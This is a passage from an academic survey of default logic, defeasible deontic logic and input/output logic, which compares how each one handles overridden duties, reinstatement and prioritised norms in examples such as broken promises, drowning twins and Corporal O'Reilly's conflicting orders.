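Suppose that the agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch. A neighbour then needs a lift to the hospital, which would take up the whole lunch hour, but the car's brakes are faulty. The programmer has entered these defaults, from weakest to strongest:

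- *lunch*: if you promised to go to lunch, go (X);
- *lift*: if a neighbour needs a lift, skip lunch and drive the neighbour (not X, and Y);
- *brakes*: if the brakes are faulty, don't drive (not Y).

All three defaults are triggered. The brakes default defeats the lift default, which defeats the lunch default. If the agent relies on the brakes default alone, that default is the only binding one, so the scenario is proper. If it relies on both the lunch and brakes defaults, the lift default still defeats the lunch default, so that scenario is not proper. The first scenario is the only proper one. The agent must not drive, and it has no duty to go to lunch, although nothing it has accepted conflicts with going.

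The neighbour's need therefore keeps some force after it is defeated, but only enough to cancel the duty to the friend. Brown lost his mission to Copenhagen in the same way in Horty's 2003 system. The need does not keep the kind of force Ross had in mind, because it gives the agent no duty to call the neighbour a taxi or to apologise.

The result also depends on how the programmer encodes the lift to the neighbour. If "skip lunch" and "drive the neighbour" are separate defaults, the faulty brakes defeat only the second. "Skip lunch" is then binding, so the agent has a duty to skip a lunch that it could easily attend.

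Horty's revised definition lets a default defeat others only if the agent can add it to its scenario, which reinstates the lunch default. An agent that relies on the lunch and brakes defaults cannot add the lift default, because it contradicts the stronger brakes default. Nothing then defeats the lunch default, and the only proper scenario contains lunch and brakes. The agent ought to leave the car and go to lunch.

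Knoks and Streit, in *Beyond reasons and obligations*, also reject the simple definition, which they call "standard albeit simplistic". They adapt a procedure from the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka. The agent takes the strongest reason first, then repeatedly adds the strongest remaining reason that is consistent with those already taken. If some pairs of reasons are unranked, the agent runs the procedure once for each way of completing the ranking. In their example, the middle of three reasons conflicts with the other two, so the agent takes the strongest and the weakest. Applied to the lift, the procedure gives the same result as Horty's revised definition.

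### Should the weakest reason come back?

Researchers who study arguments call this pattern reinstatement. A second argument defeats the first, a third defeats the second, and the first becomes acceptable again. Most nonmonotonic logics allow it, but Horty argued in 2001 that it is not generally valid when all three arguments disagree about the same conclusion. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken discusses the examples and defends reinstatement.

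In one of Horty's examples, birds fly, penguins don't, and magic penguins do. If Tweety is a magic penguin, Tweety flies. Horty holds that the reason is that Tweety is a magic penguin, not that Tweety is a bird. Reinstatement also brings back the rule about birds, so it gives the right conclusion but includes a reason that Horty rejects.

His other example shows that the conclusion can be wrong too. Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires. New employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, but new employees in department X have at least half a million. More specific rules take priority, so the rule about department X defeats the rule about new employees. Reinstatement then brings back the general rule about Microsoft employees, so a new employee in department X is a millionaire. Nothing in the example supports that conclusion, since people in department X are still new employees,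 even though they are exceptional among them.

Horty's simple definition gives the right answer here because the defeated rule about new employees still defeats the general one. The revised definition gives the wrong answer, for the same reason that it gives the right answer about lunch.

Prakken agrees that the general rule should not apply to the new employee, but blames the way Horty writes the rules. They omit that being new makes someone an exception to the general rule. Once the programmer states this separately, the exception holds whether or not the rule about half a million is defeated. In Horty's later language, the added statement would be a default from "new employee" to "the general default is out".

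In other cases, Prakken thinks the weakest rule should return. Suppose that up to six years in prison is acceptable for theft, that more than three years is not acceptable for theft out of poverty, and that only a sentence of more than four years is acceptable for theft during a riot. Each rule outranks the one before it. For someone who steals out of poverty during a riot, Prakken finds a sentence of between four and six years reasonable. This requires the general rule, since without it there is no upper limit. Similarly, suppose that John says the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible, says the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al, who is more credible still, says the suspect did. The court may believe John, because Al's testimony overrules that of Bob, the only witness who contradicts John.

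Prakken suggests that reasons about the severity of punishment only outweigh one another, whereas statistics about a narrow group make those about a broader group irrelevant. This fits Horty's distinction between overriding and exclusion. A reason that was merely outweighed should regain its force when the reason that outweighed it is defeated, but a reason that never applied to the case should not. Reasons involving promises, lifts and rescues outweigh one another, so the agent with the faulty brakes should go to lunch.

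But the revised definition has its own difficulties. In another of Horty's examples, Larry is a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. Lawyers are normally rich, but public defenders are not. People who live in Brentwood are normally rich, but those who rent there are not. Each specific rule outranks its own general rule, and no other pair is ranked. A more specific reason defeats each reason to think that Larry is rich, so he is presumably not rich.

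The simple definition gives this answer. On the revised definition, there is also a proper scenario in which Larry is rich. Suppose the agent relies on both general rules, the one about lawyers and the one about Brentwood residents. The rule about public defenders can defeat the rule about lawyers only if the agent can add it to the scenario. But it contradicts the rule about Brentwood residents, which the agent may not drop because it is not ranked below the rule about public defenders. The rule about lawyers prevents the defeat of the rule about Brentwood residents in the same way, so both rules stay in the scenario even though each should lose.

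Andersen and Rendsvig discuss a case in which Horty himself thinks his system goes wrong. In one illustration, a captain orders a soldier to join a patrol and a major orders the soldier to guard the gate, but the soldier can't do both. A colonel, who outranks them, orders anyone who joins the patrol not to guard the gate. Horty thinks the soldier should guard the gate, because the major outranks the captain and the colonel's order then never comes into force. But the revised definition also allows the soldier to join the patrol instead. The soldier's obeying the captain then helps to justify itself, because joining the patrol triggers the colonel's order, which stops the major's order from defeating the captain's.

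Andersen and Rendsvig don't share Horty's intuition. They compare whole scenarios and consider the patrol the only reasonable choice because it obeys an order from the highest rank. Their view seems hard to accept as a rule for machines, since an agent could escape an order by doing something that brings a more senior order into force.

| Case | Expected answer | Simple definition | Revised definition |
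|---|---|---|---|
| Lift with faulty brakes | Go to lunch | No duty to go | Go to lunch |
| New employee in department X | At least half a million | At least half a million | A millionaire |
| Larry | Not rich | Not rich | Undecided |
| Patrol or gate | Guard the gate, according to Horty | Guard the gate | Undecided |

Explicit exclusions correct the revised definition's results for the new employee and Larry, but not for the patrol. On the simple definition, no exclusion written in advance for the neighbour's need corrects the result for lunch. To correct it, the programmer would have to add a default that excludes the lift default whenever the brakes are faulty, and add a similar default for every other duty that might defeat a defeater.

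Reinstatement also makes it harder to say what a cautious reasoner should do. Thomason points out that a reasoner who cautiously ignores all reasons below some level of confidence can end up believing more than a less cautious one. If Rachael's remark about Eric falls below that level, for example, a cautious listener ignores it and believes that Tweety is a bird, while a less cautious listener takes Rachael seriously and suspends judgment.

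### Many weak reasons against a strong one

Defeated reasons do not combine their force in Horty's system, so Max stays at home unless the programmer adds a default for seeing both aunts together. Andersen and Rendsvig report that Horty thinks adding this default only moves the problem, since someone still has to decide by hand where to rank it.

Nair and Horty find that most other accounts also leave this decision to the user. Pollock treats a complex reason as independent of the simpler reasons that seem to make it up. Mark Schroeder assigns weights directly to sets of reasons, but does not say how the weight of a set depends on the weights of its members.

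The number of reasons on each side also makes no difference in Horty's system when the reasons are equally important. Suppose an agent has promised three friends to be at a restaurant tonight and a fourth to be at a cinema, and the promises are equally important. One proper scenario contains the three restaurant promises and another contains the cinema promise, so the conflict is unresolved, as in the case of the twins. Andersen and Rendsvig's own system compares sets of defaults first by their strongest members and then by how many members each set has at that rank, so it favors the three restaurant promises over the cinema promise.

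Their system can do this because it distinguishes defaults of equal priority from incomparable ones. Horty's ordering leaves both kinds of pair unranked. Counting reasons would be inappropriate for Sartre's student, because a second patriotic reason would not settle his choice.

In Andersen and Rendsvig's system, too, a single stronger default beats any number of weaker ones. This gives the wrong answer in the aunts example but the right one in the pond example, where no number of lunch appointments should outweigh a child's life. If reasons had ordinary weights that added up, as they might in a numerical version of default logic, enough appointments would outweigh the child's life. A designer who wants the right answer in both cases has to specify which reasons add up and which do not.

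### What the agent can conclude about a defeated reason

In Horty's system, an observer can see that the promise is a defeated reason by checking which defaults are triggered, but the agent can't derive this. The agent can derive that one default outranks another, or that a default is excluded, but its language has no expression for "this default is triggered" or "P is a reason for M". So it can state that a promise made under threat doesn't count as a reason, but not that an ordinary promise did.

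The system also lacks rules for deriving one reason from another. Nair and Horty imagine someone who has $15 and has promised to lend $5 to a friend and give $5 to charity. A film costs $7, so this person ought not to see it. Many philosophers believe there must be a reason for whatever one ought to do, and would conclude that the two promises together create a reason not to see the film. Horty's system yields the same verdict without such a reason, because keeping both promises, given the prices, entails not seeing the film.

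This avoids explosion among reasons, but it also means that a defeated reason supports only the conclusion the programmer wrote for it. For example, the promise is a defeated reason to meet the friend, but not a reason to be in town by noon or keep the lunch hour free.

Knoks and Streit add formulas of the form !X, which mean that there is a reason for X. As in Horty's 2003 system, these are premises, and the logic derives only verdicts from them. Knoks and Streit use the formulas to model a distinction, drawn from the philosophers Joshua Gert and Patricia Greenspan, between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. In their example, Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. You can easily save either of them, but if you save both you will lose your legs. The danger to each of them is a requiring reason, while the prospect of losing your legs is only a justifying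 one.

"Ought" depends only on the requiring reasons, so you ought to save both. "Must" is stricter, because it also takes justifying reasons into account and covers only what follows however the agent resolves the conflicts. You must therefore save at least one, but you may keep your legs. The reason to keep your legs can block a duty without creating one. The neighbour's need had a similar effect on the lunch, but only as a side effect of the simple definition, whereas Knoks and Streit deliberately give a reason this role.

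The four questions have these answers in Horty's default logic:

| Question | Promise overridden by the rescue | Promise made under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the theory? | Yes, as a default | Yes, as a default |
| Marked as applying today? | Yes, as triggered but defeated | No, it is excluded |
| Derivable as a pro tanto duty? | No | No |
| Able to change what comes next? | Only by defeating weaker defaults, on the simple definition | No |

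A programmer could change the third answer for the overridden promise by adding a companion default, from P to a new sentence such as "the agent has a pro tanto duty to meet the friend". The rescue doesn't contradict this sentence, so the companion would be binding even when the promise default is defeated, and other defaults could use its conclusion. In the logic, however, the sentence would be an ordinary statement with no connection to M. The programmer would have to write a companion for every duty and ensure that whatever excludes the duty also excludes its companion. Otherwise, the agent would conclude that it had a pro tanto duty to the person who threatened it.

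## How does defeasible deontic logic handle an overridden rule?

In Horty's system, an agent can state that it had a pro tanto duty only if the programmer writes a companion default for that duty. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and colleagues developed mainly for legal reasoning, tags every conclusion to show how the agent reached it. None of the usual tags marks an overridden duty, but a small change to one of them would let it do so without a companion rule.

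### Rules, defeaters and a ranking

The logic extends a family of defeasible logics that Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s. In the version that Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, describe, a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, written >, which ranks some rules above others. There are three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule (A → B) has no exceptions, as in "emus are birds".
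- A defeasible rule (A ⇒ B) is a default, as in "birds fly".
- A defeater (A ⤳ B) blocks the opposite of B but never establishes B. An example is "heavy animals may not be able to fly". An agent that learns that a bird is heavy stops concluding that it flies, but doesn't conclude that it can't.

Rules for duties have the subscript O, so P ⇒O M means that if the agent made the promise, it normally ought to meet the friend. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a ban on driving at weekends when the air is polluted. A defeater lifts the ban in an emergency without obliging anyone to drive.

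A defeater can also handle the lunch promise made under threat. It blocks the duty to go without creating a duty to stay away, the same result Horty gets by excluding the promise. But Horty excludes one particular default, while a defeater opposes every rule with the opposite conclusion. If the agent had also freely promised the restaurant's owner to come to the same lunch, the defeater would block the duty from that promise too, unless the programmer ranked the second promise above the defeater.

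### Proving and refuting a duty

A rule is applicable if the facts and earlier conclusions satisfy all its conditions, and discarded if the agent has proved that some condition fails. Leaving aside duties entered as facts, the agent can prove that it ought to do q if two things hold:

1. At least one applicable obligation rule supports q.
2. Every rule for the opposite of q is either discarded or inferior to some applicable rule for q.

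In symbols, with ∼q for the opposite of q and R[q] for the rules whose conclusion is q:

In defeasible deontic logic, an overridden rule does not block the opposite conclusion, even if the rule's conditions are met. An obligation q is defeasibly provable, written +∂O q, if at least one obligation rule for q is applicable and every rule for the opposite conclusion, ∼q, is either discarded or overridden. A rule is discarded when its conditions are shown not to be provable, and overridden when an applicable rule for q is ranked above it. The overriding rule can be different from the obligation rule used to derive q.

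According to Governatori and colleagues, only an obligation rule can beat a defeater or a permission. The tag −∂O q means that the agent has proved that it cannot derive the duty q. It can prove this if every rule for q is discarded, or if an applicable rule opposes q and no applicable rule for q is superior to the opposing rule.

The rule t need not be the rule r that the agent started from, so different rules on the same side can defeat different opposing rules. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* gives the example of a platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur suggest that it is a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill suggest that it is not. Being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, so together the two reasons for calling it a mammal defeat both opposing reasons, though neither could do so alone. The strengths of the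 rules don't add up, however, so two aunts still can't outweigh the inconvenience that keeps Max at home.

The lunch case needs three rules:

- *promise*: P ⇒O M
- *rescue*: N ⇒O R
- *clash*: O(R) ⇒O not M

The third rule, *clash*, is needed because two rules compete only if their conclusions are exact opposites. M and R are not opposites, so ranking *rescue* above *promise* would have no effect, and the agent would derive both duties. The programmer has to rank *clash* above *promise* instead.

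1. P and N are facts, so *promise* and *rescue* are applicable.
2. No rule opposes R, so the agent proves O(R).
3. This makes *clash* applicable. Its only opponent is *promise*, which it outranks, so the agent proves O(not M).
4. *Clash* opposes M, and no applicable rule for M is superior to it. The agent therefore proves that it cannot derive O(M).

If a lifeguard already has the child, *rescue* and *clash* are discarded, and the agent proves O(M) from the promise rule, which was never removed from the rule set.

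The ranking belongs to the clash rule, so that rule's wording matters. If the programmer had written the rule to cover going into the pond for any purpose, a trivial duty to fetch a neighbour's ball from the water would also override the promise.

### What a refutation leaves out

Governatori and colleagues prove that, in any theory with consistent facts and no cycles in its ranking, an agent that can prove O(q) can also refute O(not q). *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Rotolo 2023) also lets the agent infer "not O(M)" from the refutation and use it as a premise. The agent can therefore state that it has no duty to go to lunch, which is stronger than saying nothing about one. Because that duty is not in force, missing lunch does not violate it, and so does not trigger any fallback duty that the rule may name for a violation.

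*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction between override and violation. In *Fence*, a standard example, fences are banned except for dog owners, and anyone who breaks the ban ought at least to have a white fence. In the paper's calculus, the exception overrides the ban for dog owners, while anyone else who has a fence violates it. Only a violation triggers the duty to have a white fence.

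The proof that refutes O(M) can omit the promise, just as the conclusion does. Governatori and Rotolo point out that each step of a derivation can be justified by the rules and facts behind it, but refuting O(M) requires only the applicable clash rule and the lack of anything superior to it. An agent that had never promised to go to lunch but came across the same child could give exactly the same proof. An auditor who wants to know whether the rescuer let anybody down has to look up P and the promise rule separately.

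### When the ranking leaves a conflict open

A conclusion is ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports it, another supports its opposite, and the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict. Defeasible logics differ on what the agent should do next.

Suppose that in the earlier case of the neighbour's lift and the faulty brakes, there is also a clash rule, under which an agent who ought to drive ought to skip lunch, and that this rule outranks the lunch promise. If the brakes rule outranks the lift rule, the agent can't derive a duty to drive, so the clash rule is discarded. The agent therefore ought to go to lunch, a conclusion that Horty's simple definition misses.

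Suppose the brakes only squeal, and nobody has ranked the two rules about driving. The agent can't derive a duty to drive or a duty not to. *Ambiguity blocking*, the standard version of the logic, therefore discards the clash rule, so the agent still ought to go to lunch. Under *ambiguity propagation*, an opposing rule can block a conclusion even if its own conditions have only some support. The lift rule supports a duty to drive, so the clash rule blocks the duty to go to lunch, and the agent reaches no verdict about lunch.

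Antoniou and colleagues suggest propagation for cases where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, because it yields fewer conclusions. It seems the better choice here, since blocking produces a firm duty to leave the neighbour and go to lunch even though the question about the car is still open.

An unresolved conflict can create new duties. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, uses the case of the Sea Watch 3, a charity's ship that Italy banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants in certain waters. Maritime law requires ships to help nearby vessels in distress. If a ship is permitted not to help, it must alert the authorities and keep clear. When neither the ban nor the duty to help prevails, the ship is not obliged to help, so it is permitted not to and acquires the duty to alert the authorities and keep clear.

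Under blocking, the ship has no derivable duty to help, so it has a *weak permission* not to, meaning a permission that exists only because the opposite duty is not derivable. It must therefore keep clear, and breaks the law if it stays. Governatori proves that three widely used semantics for nonmonotonic reasoning do not yield the weak permission in such conflicts, so on those approaches the duty to keep clear does not arise. (An Italian court in fact ruled that maritime law prevailed.)

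Sometimes one theory needs both ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, the evidence for and against a defendant's responsibility for an offence is equally strong. The court should block the ambiguity and find the defendant not guilty. But if a wrongly accused person is entitled to compensation, the court should not infer from this verdict that the accusation was wrong. Governatori and Rotolo therefore let a rule specify the standard of proof for each of its conditions. The compensation rule can require that innocence be provable under ambiguity propagation, while the verdict requires only a proof under ambiguity blocking.

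### Does "support" record the overridden promise?

Propagation relies on support, a notion weaker than proof that looks like a natural way to record that an overridden duty had something in its favour. Antoniou and colleagues first consider counting a conclusion as supported whenever a chain of rules leads to it. Under that definition, the promise would support O(M) even during the rescue.

But they reject it because a rule that loses to a superior one should not count as support. Governatori and Rotolo keep this restriction for obligations. At the pond, *clash* is applicable and outranks *promise*, so O(M) has no support.

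The restriction is useful because, if the lift rule still counted as support when the brakes rule outranked it, the clash rule would keep blocking lunch under propagation even though the question of driving was settled. But the restriction also means that support doesn't reliably show what the agent owed. In the case of the twins, both duties have support because neither promise outranks the other, whereas an overridden promise gives its duty no support. Horty's conflict account likewise preserves something of a promise after a tie but not after an override.

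The result is stranger for a promise made under threat. A defeater can block a rule without outranking it. If the programmer leaves the defeater and the promise rule unranked, no opposing rule outranks the promise rule, so O(M) still counts as supported. The agent then has a record of support for the extorted promise, but not for a genuine promise that it broke to save a child.

| Question | Promise overridden by the rescue | Promise tied with an equal one | Promise under threat, with an unranked defeater |
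|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the theory? | Yes, as a rule | Yes, as a rule | Yes, as a rule |
| Marked as applying today? | Only as an applicable rule that loses | Yes, as supported | Yes, as supported |
| Derivable as a pro tanto duty? | No | Only as a supported duty | Only as a supported duty |
| Able to change what comes next? | No | With an added rule | With an added rule |

Maher defines a more suitable tag, which he calls a "tentative reason". It applies to a conclusion whenever an applicable rule supports that conclusion, regardless of the rules against it. Maher needs the tag only as an intermediate step in a fragment of the logic without rankings or defeaters, but the definition also allows its use in the full logic. In the pond example, there would be a tentative reason for O(M).

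Since Governatori and Rotolo already allow tags in the conditions of rules, a programmer could then write "if there is a tentative reason for O(M) and the agent did not go, it ought to apologise". This would change the last two answers in the first column to yes. A defeater would no longer be the right way to handle threats, because it leaves the promise rule applicable, so the agent would apologise to the extortionist. The programmer would instead have to make the absence of a threat a condition of the promise rule. As far as I can tell, nobody has proposed this combination, but all its parts exist.

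### Norms that change over time

In the systems above, the programmer sets the ranking. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) try to derive it in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*. They note that software for norm-following agents commonly uses three strategies from law: prefer the more specific norm (*lex specialis*), the later norm (*lex posterior*), or the norm from the higher authority (*lex superior*).

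One calculus combines Reiter's default logic with closure. It separates what a person has said from what the agent infers the person believes, and gives each statement a time, an act and a context. Obligations extend to more general acts, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. Prohibitions extend to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables. Both also extend to more specific contexts. Each of these inferences is a default that a later contrary statement can block.

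Twelve theorems cover conflicts among obligations, prohibitions and statements that an act is optional. Whenever two norms contradict each other under the inheritance rules, the later one takes precedence. For example, "don't cook vegetables" followed by "help cook vegetables" creates an exception for helping. If the order is reversed, the prohibition cancels the request for help.

In other cases, the specific norm wins regardless of how the norms are ordered. Olson and colleagues argue that the norms in these cases don't conflict. For example, if you must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables that morning, you can obey both norms by cooking something else. They conclude that *lex specialis* is a red herring.

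This is convincing for specific acts but not for specific circumstances. In Horty's example about table manners, the general rule and the asparagus rule concern the same act, eating with one's fingers. The calculus treats this as a direct conflict and follows the later statement, so a child who heard the asparagus rule first and the general rule second would conclude that asparagus requires a fork. Horty's 1994 approach, which Olson and colleagues contrast with theirs, treats the norms as an unordered set, so the asparagus exception survives.

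Ranking moral duties by recency is also dangerous. Suppose someone told the agent last year never to go to lunch while a child is drowning, and this morning told it to come to lunch. The calculus gives priority to this morning's instruction, even if a child is drowning. This is less of an objection to Olson and colleagues' model, which is meant for an agent keeping track of one person's changing wishes. The earlier statement stays in the theory with its date, but if the speaker has simply changed their mind, nobody is owed an apology.

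### Fast answers and what they cost

The strongest practical argument for defeasible deontic logic is speed. Maher shows how to compute every conclusion of a defeasible theory without variables in time proportional to the theory's size, and a working implementation is based on this method. Governatori and colleagues prove that the conclusions of their deontic version, which includes permissions, can also be computed in linear time. By contrast, finding the conclusions shared by all extensions in Reiter's default logic is co-NP-hard even for very simple rules, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

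*Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) describes a variant of defeasible logic designed for large rule sets. Its complexity is linear for theories without variables but exponential for theories in general. A rule about everyone the agent has made a promise to may therefore require a lot of computation, because a program has to consider each person separately.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) write in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* that deontic logics other than defeasible deontic logic lack defeasibility and efficient provers. Their alternative uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for the outcomes with the lowest penalties. In a dilemma between dinner with a friend and taking a child to hospital, the solver returns a single outcome, with a duty to help the child. The dinner is represented only by a penalty, which even this best outcome incurs.

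Researchers also use defeasible deontic logic for larger tasks. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) set out a method for turning legal texts into rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses the logic to encode laws for robots that plan ahead.

The speed depends partly on restricting the language. A rule's conclusion can't be "fight or serve", for instance, so the language can't express Smith's legal duty to do one or the other. The programmer has to write "if Smith ought not to fight, he ought to serve" instead, and so makes the inference that the logic was supposed to make.

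The logic also doesn't detect loops. Sally has made three equally important promises and has time to keep any two but not all three, so the programmer adds rules such as "if Sally ought to have coffee and dinner, she ought not to have lunch". To prove that Sally ought to have lunch, the agent must first refute one of the other two duties. To refute either of those, it must first prove the duty to have lunch. So the agent never proves or refutes any of the three duties.

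Each promise to the twins supports one dinner and opposes the other. Maher explains that default logic lets the agent apply either of two such rules, whereas in defeasible logic each rule stops the other. Horty's system therefore still yields a duty to dine with one twin or the other, but in defeasible deontic logic the agent refutes both duties. Adding a proposition "dine with at least one twin", which follows from either dinner, doesn't restore the duty to dine with one of them, because the agent has established neither dinner.

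If the twins are drowning and the agent can save only one, it has no duty to save either, and blocking gives it a weak permission to go home. Goble considered this result unacceptable in the traditional view of moral conflict. The programmer can avoid it by adding a separate rule that anyone who can save at least one twin ought to do so. No other rule opposes this one, so the duty is derivable, but the programmer has to anticipate the tie.

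## How do prioritised norm bases choose which norms to apply?

Defeasible deontic logic needs an extra rule to oblige a rescuer to save at least one of two drowning twins, but input/output logic does not. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 and added constraints a year later. With these constraints, it compares whole sets of norms instead of settling conflicts rule by rule.

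The norms come from a norm base, an explicit set of conditional norms that the programmer may rank. Standard deontic logic represents only the obligations that hold in a given context, not the norms behind them. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider this an obvious limitation for reasoning about agents who follow explicit norms.

### From norms to obligations

A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory if a is the case. The facts are the input and the obligations are the output. The simplest way to get from one to the other has three steps:

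1. Derive everything that follows logically from the input.
2. Collect x from every norm (a, x) whose condition a is among the results.
3. Add everything that follows logically from what step 2 collected.

In symbols, out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where G is the norm base, A is the input and Cn adds to a set its logical consequences. The lunch example has two norms, (P, M) and (N, R). If the promise is the only fact, the output is M and whatever M entails.

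In input/output logics, a fact appears in the output only if a norm requires it. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, treat this as the feature that separates these logics from default logic. The fact that a child is drowning therefore does not become obligatory, although it can in Horty's extensions.

Makinson and van der Torre also define stronger operations. One allows reasoning by cases, so an obligation holds if it follows however the unknown facts turn out. This solves the problem of the wedding invitation, because whatever Petunia does, one norm or another requires you to go.

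Another operation, reusable output, lets an obligation satisfy the condition of a further norm. If the agent ought to rescue the child, the norm (R, call an ambulance) applies before the agent has reached the water. This operation is more controversial. In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen (2007) describes an employee who ought to develop new methods and, if they do, ought to apply for a bonus. Under reusable output, the employee ought to apply for the bonus even if they never develop anything. The examples below still assume reusable output because they involve chains of norms.

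### Lunch and rescue, unranked and ranked

When two norms clash, as (a, x) and (a, not x) do, the output contains every sentence. In 2001, Makinson and van der Torre therefore added constraints, which are sentences that the output must not contradict. These constraints may be facts that the agent can no longer change or limits on what it can do. The agent then uses only maximal sets of norms, which are sets whose output is consistent with the constraints but would not be if the agent added any other norm from the base.

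Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, works through an unranked conflict of the same form as the lunch case. With the lunch norms, the steps are:

1. The input is P and N. The constraint is that M and R exclude each other.
2. Both norms apply, and together they output M and R, which breaks the constraint.
3. There are two maximal sets, {(P, M)} and {(N, R)}. The first outputs M and the second outputs R.
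4. A cautious agent accepts only what both outputs contain, which is "M or R" and its consequences.

This policy matches Horty's disjunctive account. A bolder agent could follow the conflict account instead, and so have both duties.

To use a ranking, the agent has to compare sets of norms. Parent takes a rule for this from the computer scientist Stefan Brass. One set is at least as strong as another if, for every norm only in the second, there is a norm only in the first that is at least as strong. Since (N, R) ranks above (P, M), the set with the rescue norm is stronger, and the output is R. Unlike Horty's extension, the output does not include "not M", because constraints limit the output but are not part of it. The agent ought to save the child and cannot also go to lunch, but it has no duty to miss lunch.

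The rule also gives the right answer for Sally when her lunch matters more than the coffee and the coffee more than the dinner. The set containing lunch and coffee ranks above both other pairs, so she can work out which promises to keep without Horty's revised definition of defeat.

### Three orders, three answers

The choice of method matters more when obeying one norm triggers another. Horty's standard example is Corporal O'Reilly, who has orders from three officers. From the lowest rank to the highest:

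- The captain orders him to turn the heat on in winter ("do A").
- The major orders him not to open the window in winter ("do not do B").
- The colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on ("if A, do B").

It is winter, and O'Reilly can obey any two of his three orders, but not all of them. Liao and colleagues compute his obligations by three methods.

The greedy method applies, at each step, the strongest norm whose condition already holds and whose conclusion causes no contradiction. At first nothing establishes that the heat is on, so the condition of the colonel's order does not hold. O'Reilly accepts the major's order and then the captain's. The condition of the colonel's order now holds, but the order contradicts the major's, so the output is A and not B.

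The fixed-point method starts from a guess at the output. It finds the norms that would apply if the guess were true, then goes through them from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict a stronger one. The guess is accepted only if this procedure returns it. If O'Reilly guesses "A and B", all three orders apply. The colonel's order gives B and blocks the major's, and the captain's gives A, so the result matches the guess. If he guesses "A and not B", all three orders apply again, but the result is A and B, so the guess is rejected.

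The best-set method goes through all the norms from strongest to weakest, whether or not they apply yet, and keeps each one that the agent can obey together with those already kept. O'Reilly can obey both the colonel and the major by leaving the heat off. Adding the captain's order would force him to break one of the three, so the method leaves it out. The output is not B.

| Method | O'Reilly ought to | Order left unfulfilled |
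|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Turn the heat on and keep the window closed | The colonel's |
| Fixed point | Turn the heat on and open the window | The major's |
| Best set | Keep the window closed | The captain's |

Liao and colleagues explain the first two answers as the results of different ways of comparing arguments. The argument for opening the window uses the captain's order and then the colonel's, while the argument against uses only the major's. If an argument is as strong as its weakest norm, the argument for opening loses because of the captain's low rank, which gives the greedy answer. If an argument is as strong as its last norm, the argument for opening wins because of the colonel's rank, which gives the fixed-point answer. The best-set answer needs a further rule that rejects every argument containing a norm outside the best set.

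If the heat is already on when the orders arrive, all three methods have O'Reilly open the window. They disagree only about whether he should bring about that situation.

### Which officer may O'Reilly disobey?

Liao and colleagues aim to represent the three methods rather than choose between them. Hansen traces the greedy method to work on default logic, including a 1994 paper by Gerhard Brewka, and rejects it because it can sacrifice the highest-ranking norm to satisfy two lower ones. Brewka and Thomas Eiter later proposed the fixed-point method for default reasoning. It avoids this fault by checking a proposed result against every norm that the result would trigger.

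Horty defends the fixed-point answer in a 2006 draft that Hansen quotes. Suppose O'Reilly faces a court martial for disobeying any order, unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns on the heat and opens the window, he obeys the captain and the colonel. He disobeys the major, but has an excuse, since keeping the window closed would have meant disobeying the colonel.

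Hansen accepts the rule about excuses but thinks Horty applies it at the wrong moment. Before O'Reilly touches the heating, he can obey the major without disobeying the colonel. The major's and colonel's orders conflict only once he has obeyed the captain. He may therefore ignore the captain's order, because obeying it would force him to disobey a superior.

Hansen's own example has the same structure. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend asks you to drive to a party, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink there. Your mother's request ranks highest and the acquaintance's lowest. Under the greedy method, you drink and drive. Under the fixed-point method, you drink and don't drive your friend. Under the best-set method, you drive without drinking, which is the sensible answer.

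Fixed points have two further problems. The first is that adding a weak norm can cancel a stronger one. Without the captain's order, O'Reilly ought to keep the window closed. Adding that order, the weakest of the three, releases him from the major's, and Hansen finds it hard to explain why a weak norm should have that effect. The second problem is that some norm bases have no fixed point. Suppose a doctor orders you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends want you to go out without one, and your aunt, who ranks last, wants you to write to her. If you include the friends' wish, the doctor's order applies and defeats it. If you exclude the wish, the doctor's order no longer applies, so there is no reason to exclude it. Neither choice gives a fixed point, so the method cannot properly establish even that you should write to your aunt. The best-set method keeps the doctor's order and your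 aunt's request.

Hansen also argues from how the agent should feel afterwards. Suppose self-defence outranks your pacifist ideals, which outrank a friend's request that you provoke a man who will then attack you. On Horty's reasoning, you may provoke him and fight back, because self-defence excuses the breach of your ideals. Hansen thinks you should then feel guilt and not merely regret, because you created the conflict by doing something you should not have done. This distinction is useful for an agent that records its overridden duties. The agent met the drowning child by chance, but it could also override a promise by putting itself in a situation where a more important duty applies.

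The best-set method assumes that an agent obeys a conditional norm as long as it doesn't meet the condition without doing what the norm requires. For example, if someone tells you to visit them whenever you come to Luxembourg, you do nothing wrong by staying at home. Hansen therefore tests whether the agent can make "if a, then x" true for every norm in the set, where a is the norm's condition and x is what it requires, even when a is false. The agent uses these sentences only to choose the set, and derives its obligations from the conditional norms themselves.

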